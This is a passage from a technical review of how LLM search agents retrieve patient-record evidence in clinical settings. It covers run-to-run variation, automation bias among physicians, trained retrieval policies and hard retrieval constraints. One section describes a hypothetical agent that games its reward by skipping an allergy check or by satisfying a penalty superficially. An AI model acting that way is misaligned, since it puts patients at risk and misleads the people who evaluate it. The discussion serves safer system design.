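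Running each agent three times and taking the majority answer reduces errors only for the second agent, because the first gives the same wrong answer every time. If the second agent's runs are independent, its majority answer is wrong only when at least two runs are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.0012.

| Agent | Errors per 1,000 patients, one run | Errors per 1,000 patients, majority of three |
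|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on the same 2% of cases | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong at random on 2% of runs | 20 | 1.2 |
| Half its errors fixed, half random | 20 | 10.3 |

Random errors are also easier to detect because they make repeated runs disagree. With the second agent, about 59 cases in 1,000 would have at least one run that disagreed with the others. A doctor who reviewed those 59 would see almost every case in which any run was wrong. The first agent's errors would never trigger such a review.

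However, errors that recur on every run are easier to find and repair. A tester who sees the same 20 cases fail each time can look for what they have in common. With the random agent, a second run of a failed case gives the right answer 98% of the time, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce the advice that injured a patient.

In practice, some errors recur across attempts. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the number of effective votes among N attempts as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and three count as 1.9. The bottom row of the table above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

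Medical questions show the same problem. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a system that samples eight answers to each question and searches for evidence only when they disagree. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed on 59% of licensing-exam questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong, or about 8% of all the questions. If each sample had a 50% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, eight independent samples would all give it only 0.4% of the time. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would probably do better, but with any model, this system won't search for evidence when all eight samples agree on a wrong answer.

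Using different models helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Conventional software can have the same problem. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

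These studies mostly concern the claims a model treats as true, rather than the evidence it misses. Results from the Adobe search agent described earlier suggest that much missed evidence is not random either, since about four-fifths of the agent's misses were on questions where it never found the right page in ten runs.

Majority voting can make a retrieval problem worse. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of finding the penicillin note, and every run that misses it recommends amoxicillin. The majority of three runs would avoid amoxicillin only 35% of the time, because two runs without the note outvote one that has it. Pooling the evidence from all three runs would include the note 78% of the time. A fact such as an allergy should therefore affect the recommendation even if only one run finds it.

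All of this requires more than one run, but an agent usually runs only once per request. A patient whose doctor asks once faces the same 2% risk from either agent. Published results can instead combine several runs. Gourabathina and colleagues, for example, queried each model three times and scored the majority answer, so a hospital that asks once may get less stable advice than they measured.

Variation therefore doesn't add risk by itself if the error rate stays the same. But it shows that the outcome of a search depends on chance, which is a good reason to worry about the error rate when a patient's allergy is recorded only in one old note.

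### Doctors disagree too

A defender of clinical agents could object that nobody expects two doctors to give identical advice. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026) asked 228 anaesthetists to grade how ill 20 fictional patients were before surgery. At least 70% of the anaesthetists chose the same grade for only five of the patients.

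Treatment decisions vary as well. *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries* describes a survey in which 111 trauma surgeons decided whether to operate on 27 pelvic fractures. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.39. Nearly all would have operated in four cases and almost none in five, so most of the disagreement was over the other 18. For acute inflammation of the gallbladder, *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* reports kappas of 0.44 to 0.58 within three groups of specialists.

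Repeated runs of one agent are better compared to one doctor judging the same case twice than to different doctors disagreeing. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a survey in which surgeons judged 19 cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed.

By that standard, some models look consistent. Soerensen and colleagues gave their 20 cases to four AI systems nine times each, over three days. Claude gave the same grade every time for all 20 patients, Gemini for 19, ChatGPT for 18 and Perplexity for 14. In some cases, a model disagreed with the anaesthetists' most common grade on all nine runs. However, each case was a short description containing all the relevant facts. An agent that has to find those facts in a long record has many more opportunities to vary.

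The source of the disagreement also matters. In *Impact of Next-Generation Sequencing on Surgical Decision-Making in Branch-Duct IPMN*, 130 physicians chose how to manage patients with a type of pancreatic cyst before and after seeing genetic test results. The share of identical choices rose from 56.6% to 79.5%. Much of their disagreement came from missing information and went away once they all had the same results. An agent with a varying path instead gives the answering model different information about the same patient on different runs. Two doctors who both know about the swollen face may reasonably choose different antibiotics, but neither has a good reason to choose penicillin.

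Another reply, from Shyr and colleagues, is that clinicians can explain their reasoning and put a disagreement in context, while a language model offers no rigorous account of why its answers vary. Being able to ask a surgeon why she would operate is a real advantage, but her explanation may be incomplete. Dlugos and colleagues list stress, fatigue and time pressure among the causes of inconsistent decisions, and a tired doctor may sincerely give a clinical reason for a choice that fatigue influenced. An agent's transcript also records every note it opened and every search it ran, which doctors rarely write down. A reviewer can therefore see that the agent never opened the penicillin note, even if the transcript does not show why.

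Human inconsistency also doesn't justify adding more inconsistency with agents. Dlugos and colleagues reject the idea that random errors cancel out. If some patients get an unnecessary heart investigation and others miss one they need, the overall rate of investigation may look right even though both groups get the wrong care.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

A harmful recommendation injures the patient only if someone acts on it, and most designs rely on a clinician to stop it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each worked through six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious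 errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The loss on the flawed cases may have been about twice as large, since half of that group's advice was sound. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the planted errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

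In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that uses an LLM to guide its search of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the agent's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the agent's answers, they corrected 110 of their 736 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong.

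In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the agent was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them, or 65%. What they thought of the citations made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|
| None supported the agent's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. Still, the result suggests that a change in the evidence can matter even when the agent's recommendation stays the same. If two runs give the same wrong advice, the one that retrieves a persuasive citation is more likely to mislead the doctor.

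Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. The physicians in this study did so, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions. Warnings may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, some participants saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw only the recommendations. The ratings came from three other language models, which were checking errors that the researchers had planted. The ratings might be less useful against natural errors, because different models often share them.

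All three studies gave physicians a written case they could check the advice against. A missed item in a patient's record is harder to catch. If the agent recommends amoxicillin because it never opened the nurse's note, the advice still fits the X-ray, the guideline and the hospital's allergy list. The admitting doctor would have to find the note herself, but the hospital gave her the agent partly to save her from reading the whole record.

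## Can a trained retrieval policy make the choice more stable?

A retrieval policy is the rule for choosing the next action in a search, given the search's current state. In GSEM, that rule is mostly a prompt. The language model reads its instructions and the shortlist, and its general training determines how likely it is to take each action. Han and colleagues suggest an alternative policy that learns from feedback, which would change these probabilities according to how earlier searches turned out.

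### Retrieval as a series of decisions

Researchers usually describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and rewards. In a GSEM walk, the state is the patient's case, the current experience, the experiences visited and collected so far, and the shortlist. The actions are to collect, explore, backtrack or stop, and exploring each candidate is a separate action. The reward could be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state and is trained to maximize the average reward.

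A search through a patient's record is harder to describe this way, because the agent can't know what is in a note it hasn't opened. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a diagnostic consultation as partially observable. Its agent chooses each action based on what it has done and found so far.

The reward comes only at the end, so the training program has to determine which steps contributed to it. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the same case several times, then makes the actions in runs that scored above the group's average more likely and those in the other runs less likely.

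The effect is easiest to follow at a single step. In the pneumonia example, the model had a 38% chance of exploring the earlier-recovery experience and a 36% chance of exploring the antibiotic-reaction one. Suppose walks that explore the antibiotic-reaction experience earn an average reward of 0.9 and all others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.644. A basic training rule changes the model's score for each option by the step size, times the option's probability, times the difference between its reward and the overall average. With a step size of 5, one update gives:

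| Option | Probability before | Average reward | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore earlier recovery | 38% | 0.5 | −0.27 | 27% |
| Explore antibiotic reaction | 36% | 0.9 | +0.46 | 53% |
| Everything else | 26% | 0.5 | −0.19 | 20% |

At a temperature of 1, the chance that two runs choose the same row rises from 34% to 39%. If further updates raised the probability of the antibiotic-reaction option to 95%, that chance would be about 90%. At a temperature of zero, the benefit is that the gap widens from two points to 26, so a rounding error or small rewording that moves the probabilities by three or four points could no longer reverse it.

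Training widens the margin between options only when they earn different rewards. If searching for "allergy" and searching for "penicillin" both lead to the old note, a reward for correct answers favors neither search. Paths would still vary, but that variation shouldn't affect the patient.

GSEM's own feedback can't widen this margin, because it changes only scores that the model never receives. As long as both experiences stay on the shortlist, the model's preference between them stays at 38% to 36%, however often one has helped.

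### Learning a value for each memory

A designer can store what the system learns in the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or outside the model. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and learns a value for each stored memory.

Their program first finds the memories most similar to the new task and discards any below a similarity threshold. It puts similarity and learned value on a common scale, ranks the remaining memories by a weighted average of the two, and gives the top few to the model. No language model chooses among the memories, so the same task and the same stored values should produce the same selection.

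After the task, the program updates the value Q of each memory it used to Q + α(r − Q), where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a success (r = 1) raises a value of 0.50 to 0.55 and a failure (r = 0) lowers it to 0.45. Repeated updates move the value towards the average reward of the tasks that used the memory. GSEM's rule doesn't subtract the old value, so if an experience's feedback is positive on average, its value keeps rising until it reaches the maximum of 1.

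MemRL's rule is better than GSEM's, but both still reward memories that made no difference to a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that when the model receives several memories, it is unclear which one should get credit.

The values never fully settle either. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the variance of a value is at most α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward, where α is the learning rate, provided the model and the mix of tasks do not change. If two memories lead to success 80% and 75% of the time and the learning rate is 0.1, the worse one would have the higher value about 36% of the time, assuming the two values vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve. A learning rate of 0.01 would reduce this to about 12%, but the values would take about ten times as many cases to adjust to a real change.

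Zhang and colleagues tested MemRL on programming, computer administration, databases, a simulated household and difficult exam questions. After ten passes through the same tasks, its success rate averaged 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for the best competing memory system and 63.1% with no memory. On new tasks from four of the five areas, with the memory frozen, the rates were 79.4%, 76.6% and 70.9% respectively. Ranking by learned value alone made performance volatile, and giving value and similarity equal weight worked best.

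The *MemRL* paper also reports how often the agent failed a task it had previously solved. Such tasks made up 4.1% of MemRL's failures and 5.1% of the competing system's. MemRL's share rose to 7.3% without the similarity threshold and the common scale. This is some evidence of greater stability over time, although in the *PATH-Bench* tests described earlier, MemRL got worse at tasks that recurred among other tasks.

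Scoring each memory with a single number works poorly for safety information. A warning about antibiotic reactions might change the answer for only one patient in fifty. Its average reward would barely differ from that of an irrelevant memory, so the program could rank it below a generally useful tip about pneumonia.

### Replaying earlier searches

Reusing a path that worked before is another way to make searches more alike. *REMINDRAG* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores earlier searches in the links of a memory graph. A language model walks the graph and answers the question, then identifies which links contributed to its answer. The program stores a vector on each link. It moves the vector towards the question's embedding if the link helped, and otherwise reduces the part of the vector that points in the question's direction.

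When a similar question arrives, replay uses code to follow the links whose vectors match it and load everything they lead to, so vector comparisons replace many of the model's choices. The model then checks whether the loaded material is enough to answer, and resumes the walk only if it isn't.

Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on general questions that require combining several facts. Before the final test, the system went through either the same questions or reworded versions up to three times.

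| Earlier passes | Accuracy, same wording (%) | Accuracy, reworded (%) | Tokens per question, same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.22 | not reported | 10,160 |
| One | 79.78 | 75.53 | 7,730 |
| Two | 84.04 | 73.40 | 6,560 |
| Three | 87.62 | 78.72 | 5,890 |

Most of the gain did not carry over to reworded questions. The gap between the two wordings grew from about 4 percentage points after one training pass to 9 after three, so training seems to have made the system more sensitive to wording. The exact gaps are uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a test set of fewer than 100 questions, but a second set of questions, about long documents, showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

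The system also learns from its own answers without feedback on whether they are correct. In one case Hu and colleagues show, the first search missed one of two film directors, the program weakened the irrelevant links, and the second search succeeded. But if the first search about the woman with pneumonia stops at her earlier chest infection and the model judges that sufficient, the program strengthens that path. The next doctor who asks about her could then get the same incomplete evidence faster and more consistently.

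### Training the model to search

Changing a model's weights can affect every decision it makes, including those about items it has never seen. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search hospital records for 3,000 training questions, then created ClinSeek-35B-A3B by training a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to imitate those searches. Training raised the smaller model's average F1 from 19.5 to 35.6 on 500 new questions from AgentEHR-Bench, which covered topics such as diagnoses, laboratory tests and procedures. Sol scored 38.8 and Claude Opus 5 scored 31.6.

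The model's searches changed as well as its answers. It read 72% of the available tables, up from 36%, and opened imaging or discharge notes for 74% of questions, up from 12%. An agent that routinely opens notes has a better chance of finding an allergy that nobody copied into a list. Still, an F1 of 35.6 means the model misses many correct items or adds many wrong ones.

Imitation doesn't necessarily make a model more consistent than its teacher. Training raises the probability the model gives to the teacher's recorded actions, and the best fit takes each action as often as the teacher does. If Sol opens old notes first in 60% of similar searches, a perfect imitator would also do so in 60%. A developer could train only on searches that follow one preferred order, but Wu and colleagues do not report doing this. They measured agreement between repeated runs only for Sol, so it is unknown whether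 ClinSeek-35B-A3B searches more consistently than the model it started from.

Other medical agents learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, which earns rewards for finding supporting evidence as well as for correct diagnoses. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a model proposes examinations and a simulator returns the results.

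Zhan and colleagues trained an agent with 8 billion parameters on simulated consultations based on published cases of rare disease. The agent can interview the patient, order tests, consult specialists and search the literature. It correctly diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 test cases, 12.4 percentage points more than the same model after imitation training alone. In 32.5% of cases, it both made the correct diagnosis and obtained at least half of the available test evidence.

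The reward for a correct diagnosis is 0.10 + 0.90√c, where c is the share of imaging records for which the agent has obtained a specialist's report. With four such records, a correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with one and 1.00 with all four. This discourages guessing. But the fourth report adds only 0.12, whichever one it is, so an agent loses little by leaving out the most important report.

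*MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses a reward for faithfulness and compares individual sentences in the answer with the retrieved evidence. That should discourage inventing findings, but it can't penalise leaving one out. If the agent never opened the penicillin note, a recommendation of amoxicillin could still be faithful to the X-ray report and the guideline.

These rewards could make searches more stable by favouring evidence that reliably helps. But no study appears to report how often a medical search agent trained this way collects the same evidence when it repeats a search.

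A developer can also train the search tool rather than the agent. In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model for agents that search several times. For each query, they had a language model rate the relevance of 20 candidate passages. They also gave the agent each passage in turn and let it continue to a final answer. The best passage had to be relevant and lead to a correct answer, and the embedding model learned to rank it above the others.

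Average accuracy on seven sets of general questions rose from 41.8% with the best competing retriever to 45.0%. The agent also needed about 10% to 15% fewer searches on the two sets where Liu and colleagues counted them. Fewer searches give two runs fewer chances to diverge, but they did not measure whether runs agreed more often.

### Rewarding agreement

Most of these methods reward correct answers and might improve consistency as a side effect. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) reward consistency directly in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*.

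Their measure compares two runs from the same starting point. At each step, a language model rates the two actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they are contradictory and 0.5 if they are somewhere in between. The score is the sum of these ratings, with later steps given less weight. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, ratings of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0 give a score of 0.9 + 0.405, or about 1.3. A small neural network learns to predict the score from the conversation so far, and training rewards the agent for keeping the prediction low.

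Abichandani and colleagues tested this on two sets of tool-use tasks, with four models on each. They measured variation as the standard deviation of the agent's progress across runs, divided by its average progress. In runs at temperature zero, variation fell in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to 50.5%.

The measure of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so a higher average can lower it without the runs becoming much more alike. For one small model on customer-service tasks, the reported variation fell by 31% while average progress rose from 0.200 to 0.274. Multiplying the variation by average progress before and after training suggests that the standard deviation fell by only about 6%. This estimate is rough because the published variation is an average over tasks.

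After training, a direct measure of disagreement in a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on shorter tasks but hardly changed on the customer-service tasks, going from 0.873 to 0.875. Abichandani and colleagues also prove that a score below 0.25 guarantees a dominant choice of next action. At 0.1, for example, at least 80% of the probability falls on equivalent actions. Both trained scores are above 0.25, so the guarantee doesn't apply to either.

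The gain in consistency also came with a lower success rate. On the shorter tasks, the same model completed 25.0% of runs after training, down from 29.7%, a difference of only three runs out of 64, although its average progress rose slightly. On one customer-service task, training made the model fail more consistently, with average progress falling from 0.375 to 0.125 and the spread between runs narrowing.

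An agent that always stops immediately would get a perfect consistency score. The researchers think they avoided this by starting with agents that were already fairly competent. In their experiment, adding a reward for progress made both consistency and average progress worse, even though it seems like an obvious safeguard. They suspect the progress reward came too rarely to guide individual steps.

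Greater agreement can also hide errors. Suppose an agent finds the penicillin note on 40% of runs. Three runs would disagree about it 72% of the time, which could alert a doctor. If training then taught the agent to stop after retrieving the earlier chest infection, so that it found the note on only 2% of runs, three runs would disagree 6% of the time. The agent would look much more reliable while missing the allergy almost every time.

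### Training on reworded cases

Training can reduce prompt sensitivity more directly if the training data includes the same case in several wordings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RetiJev* with small models that choose between fixed answers to questions about eye disease. They generated notes from structured findings, so code could compute the correct grade and rewording a note would not change its grade. They then had a language model extract the findings from each note and kept only the notes where it recovered every value exactly.

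In a pilot with three grading systems, one model was trained on standard notes and another on the same notes plus one rewording of each.

| Notes in the test | Trained on standard notes (%) | Trained on standard and reworded notes (%) | General 27-billion-parameter model, no special training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 | 99.9 | 87.2 |
| Reworded | 83.0 | 99.5 | 84.7 |
| Reworded by a different language model | 78.1 | 97.4 | 83.3 |

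Training on a single style made the first model sensitive to wording. It beat the general model by 12 points on familiar wording but did worse than the general model on unfamiliar wording. Adding one reworded version of each case to the training data removed almost all of that weakness, even on notes from a language model that wrote none of the training notes.

For questions about clinical decisions, Liu and colleagues also penalised the model when its answer probabilities differed between wordings of the same case. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 80.3% on new decision questions and from 65.9% to 68.9% on new diagnosis questions, though the second gain is only about five questions out of 164.

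Although RetiJev doesn't retrieve anything and all its notes are synthetic, a similar method could work for a search agent. A developer could write the pneumonia case as a full sentence, as "71F, CAP, abx?" and in several other ways, then train the agent to find the same essential notes each time. Deciding which notes are essential is the difficult part, because code can compute a disease grade from structured findings but usually can't compute the right search.

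### A reward that favours skipping the allergy check

Suppose an agent that always searches for allergies answers 90% of cases correctly, and skipping the search raises this to 91%, perhaps because the search returns dozens of routine notes that distract the model. Over 5,000 cases, skipping the search produces 50 more correct answers, but it also leads to one error that seriously endangers a patient, such as giving penicillin to someone who has reacted to it.

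| Average reward | Always checks | Always skips |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy, minus 100 for each serious error | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy, minus 0.02 for each skipped check | 0.90 | 0.89 |

A policy trained only on accuracy learns to skip the check. It would skip it consistently, so it would do excellently on a test that compares repeated runs.

Subtracting a penalty for each serious error outweighs the one-point gain in accuracy, on average, if the penalty is above 50, since 50 divided by 5,000 is 0.01. But the error may never occur during training. Zhan and colleagues used 16 cases in each of 256 updates, or 4,096 in total. If each case were a new patient drawn at random, there would be a 44% chance that none was the one patient in 5,000 for whom the error occurs.

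Under some training methods, the size of the penalty for a mistake would also make no difference. The version of GRPO that Zhan and colleagues use subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose that in nine runs on a patient with a hidden allergy, eight find the allergy and earn 1, and one misses it. The run that missed it gets an adjusted score of −2.83 whether its reward was 0 or −100, because a larger penalty increases its distance from the average and the standard deviation by the same proportion. If all nine runs miss the allergy, they all earn the same reward and the program learns nothing from the case. In GSEM, feedback can't go below −1, so a fatal mistake can count no more than any other completely wrong answer.

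Penalising the skipped check itself is easier, because the program can detect on every run whether the agent made the check. The penalty only has to exceed 0.01, the average gain from skipping. A developer can also set a limit, such as skipping the check in at most 1 case in 1,000, and have the program raise the penalty until the agent meets it. But because this limit applies to the average across all cases, the skipped checks could still all fall on one group, such as patients with very long records.

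The agent may also learn to avoid the penalty without doing anything useful. It could search for "allergy", read the hospital's empty allergy list and stop. Zhan and colleagues guard against a similar shortcut by giving credit only for obtaining the specialist's report, and not for ordering or viewing an image or requesting the same report twice. An allergy penalty would likewise need to depend on whether the agent had read the notes that mention past reactions.

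Developers can add more training cases with hidden allergies. If one case in ten has one, 4,096 cases would include about 410. The cases would need to vary in wording and in where the allergy appears, or the agent might learn to check for allergies only when a case resembles the artificial ones. Even then, training makes the agent much more likely to check but doesn't guarantee it, whereas ordinary program code can require the check on every run.

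### Testing again after each update

Further training can change searches that nobody meant to change. An update that teaches an agent to open more notes might also make it run out of steps before it reaches the guideline. Retraining the embedding model could change even more searches. The average score may rise even though the new version misses evidence for some patients that the old version always found, so a developer has to compare the two versions case by case.

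Systems that learn after every case make this harder, because they may change within a day of passing the test. With GSEM or MemRL, a hospital could freeze the stored values, collect feedback separately, and apply it only in a new version that has been through the same tests. Until then, the agent would not learn from its most recent cases, including any that revealed a dangerous mistake.

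## Which hard constraints can be placed on retrieval, and what do they cost?

A hard constraint is a condition that ordinary program code enforces on every run, whatever the language model chooses. An instruction to "always check allergies" and an optional allergy-checking tool are not hard constraints, because the model can still skip the check in both cases.

GSEM already has some hard constraints, such as the limit of 60 steps and the shortlist of five candidates. These restrict the search but don't guarantee that it returns any particular piece of evidence.

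### Required and forbidden evidence

Before the agent starts, code can compute two sets of items for the patient. The required set, S, holds the items that the evidence must include, and the forbidden set, F, holds the items that it must not include. The model then searches as it likes and collects a set M. The final evidence, E, is:

E = (S ∪ M) \ F

E contains everything in S or M that is not in F. If an item is in both S and F, the rules contradict each other, and the program sends the case to a person.

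If S and F share no items, E contains all of S and nothing from F, whatever the model collected. The temperature, the wording of the question and the model version can change M but not this result, so it holds even for paths that no tester has seen. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) contrasts such guarantees with statistical guardrails, which have a pass rate on a sample of test cases. The value of the guarantee still depends on the quality of the rules and the data.

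Suppose the woman with pneumonia also has poor kidney function. Her latest blood test shows an estimated filtration rate of 25, down from 70 five years ago. A healthy value is about 90 or more. Code puts four items in S: the old note about penicillin, the latest kidney result, her list of current drugs, and the guideline page on antibiotic doses in kidney disease. It puts two in F: the five-year-old kidney result and a lesson from a past case that recommends amoxicillin.

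| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model collects | X-ray report, pneumonia guideline, amoxicillin lesson | X-ray report, earlier chest infection, old kidney result |
| Code removes | Amoxicillin lesson | Old kidney result |
| Code adds | The four required items | The four required items |
| Final evidence | X-ray report, pneumonia guideline, four required items | X-ray report, earlier chest infection, four required items |

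Neither search found the penicillin note, but both runs now have it. They also have the kidney result, which the agent needs if it avoids penicillin by choosing levofloxacin, an antibiotic from another family. Doctors reduce the dose of levofloxacin when the kidneys work poorly.

The overlap between the two runs rises from 0.2 for what the model collected, M (one shared item out of five), to 0.71 for the final evidence, E (five out of seven). The model's own choices vary as much as before, so a tester should measure the overlap between runs separately for M and E.

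The rules that define the forbidden set F need care. If F included every item that mentions penicillin, it would include the nurse's note, which is also in S, and the program would have to stop and get a person's input. The old kidney result is misleading for choosing a dose, but a doctor who wants to know how fast the patient's kidneys are failing would need it, so F should depend on the question as well as the patient. Removing the amoxicillin lesson also doesn't stop the model from recommending amoxicillin, because its training covered the drug.

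The hardest part of this example is computing S. Nobody copied the penicillin reaction into the hospital's allergy list, so a rule based on that list would leave the note out of S, and the patient could still get amoxicillin even though the formula worked as designed. To avoid this, a program has to search the text of the notes for safety facts before anyone asks a question.

### Safety facts with every question

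*MedGraph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory in which a language model reads each doctor-patient conversation once, extracts dated facts, and records whom each fact concerns. The model labels four kinds as safety facts: allergies, contraindications (reasons not to use a treatment), drug interactions, and past surgery or bleeding. Its instructions include the line "Better too many than one missed."

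Code then adds all of the patient's safety facts to the prompt with every question, without testing their relevance or limiting their number. These facts act as a required set. Code also keeps a forbidden set, facts about other people, out of the evidence. If a patient once asked about her father's tablets, those tablets won't appear among her own.

Zhang and colleagues tested MedGraph on 967 questions about ten synthetic patients from a Chinese benchmark. Each patient's history mixed roughly 100 sessions about the patient with 200 about general health or other people's care. For 89 of the questions, they identified a safety fact that the answer required.

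| Memory system | Needed safety fact missing (%) | Questions with other people's facts in the evidence (%) | Accuracy on safety questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 38.2 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| REMem, an agent that searches a graph | 80.9 | 63.6 | 25.6 |
| MedGraph | 1.1 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| MedGraph without the added safety facts | 49.4 | 0.1 | 56.0 |
| MedGraph without the filter on other people | 1.1 | 57.8 | 57.1 |

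Of these systems, REMem is the closest to LLM-guided retrieval, and it missed the needed fact most often. That is weak evidence against LLM-guided retrieval in general, because REMem's notes were written in English from Chinese conversations and the systems retrieved different amounts of text. Removing one part of MedGraph at a time gives a fairer comparison. Without the added list of facts, the needed fact was missing for 44 of the 89 questions, compared with one question with the list.

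Searching by relevance can miss a warning when the question gives the search little to match. A patient whose knee pain had returned asked whether it was all right to take a painkiller again, without naming a drug. The correct answer was to avoid ibuprofen, because it could damage the kidneys in combination with two of the patient's other drugs. A memory system called MemOS had stored a warning about this interaction but did not retrieve it.

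MedGraph never removes a safety fact, so an allergy stays on the list even if a specialist later rules it out. Many people with a penicillin allergy in their records turn out not to be allergic when doctors test them. If the woman with pneumonia were one of them, the agent might steer her doctors away from a suitable drug for the rest of her life. The obvious fix is to mark the allergy as ruled out, with the date and the clinician's name. Letting a language model make that change would be risky, because one misreading could remove the warning from every later question.

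The system also still depends on a language model to extract the facts. If the model has a 95% chance of extracting the swollen face from the old note, it will miss that fact for one in 20 such patients, and the fact will then be absent from the list for every later question. Because the error is now fixed in the record instead of varying between searches, repeated runs will no longer disagree about it. However, a pharmacist can check one list for each patient instead of every search.

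### Limits on the query and the search area

A structured query can guarantee that retrieved items have the right type and date, which similarity search can't. *ClinicalTrACE* describes an agent that uses such queries to answer questions about patient records. The agent was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and 55.3% for a model trained on 400,000 examples. Restricting the search by category added 12.6 points, while increasing the model's size from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters added only 5.1.

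For the woman with pneumonia, a query for the most recent kidney test returns the same result every time, as long as the record doesn't change. Similarity search might return any of a dozen kidney tests that look nearly alike. But a query for entries in the "allergy" category returns nothing, because the reaction is in a nurse's note. An agent that takes this empty result to mean she has no allergies would do worse than one that searched the notes. The program should distinguish "no known allergies" from "nobody has recorded any".

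*ClinicalTrACE* also includes a way to predict errors from the steps the agent took. When the agent answers only the 75% of questions where it seems most reliable, its accuracy rises to 97.9%. If both accuracy figures apply to the same mix of questions, the agent would answer 750 out of 1,000 questions and get about 16 wrong. A person would have to handle the other 250, of which the agent would have gotten about 43 wrong.

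Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital*, limit where an agent can search. Each agent runs under its own user account, and the operating system blocks it from opening files outside its assigned folders, even if a misleading document leads the model to try. This enforces a forbidden set before the search rather than after it.

Each patient's record inside the permitted folders is a tree of hospital admissions and documents. At each level, the model reads a short description of every branch and chooses which to open. Code stops the search at a maximum depth, and the agent never reads branches the model did not choose.

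Yang and colleagues tested this search, but not the security limits, on 300 questions about 100 real patient records. They compared it with similarity search restricted by fixed labels. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant.

| | Tree search | Similarity search with label filters |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all questions | 0.779 | 0.352 |
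| Recall, all questions | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| Recall, 100 hardest questions | 0.846 | 0.701 |
| Recall, other 200 questions (calculated) | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The tree search retrieved far less irrelevant material and did better on the hardest questions, which spanned several hospital stays. The last row, derived from the two above it, shows that the tree search missed more on the easier questions. The comparison may favour the tree search because a language model generated the questions using the same descriptions that guided the search.

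Those descriptions can omit safety facts, because a language model wrote each one-sentence summary after reading only the first 1,500 characters of the document. If the nurse recorded the swollen face at the end of a long note about a dental abscess, the summary would probably mention only the abscess. Nothing in it would then lead the model to open the note when asked about pneumonia. A required set therefore has to reach the prompt whichever branches the model chooses.

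### Answers made of guideline text

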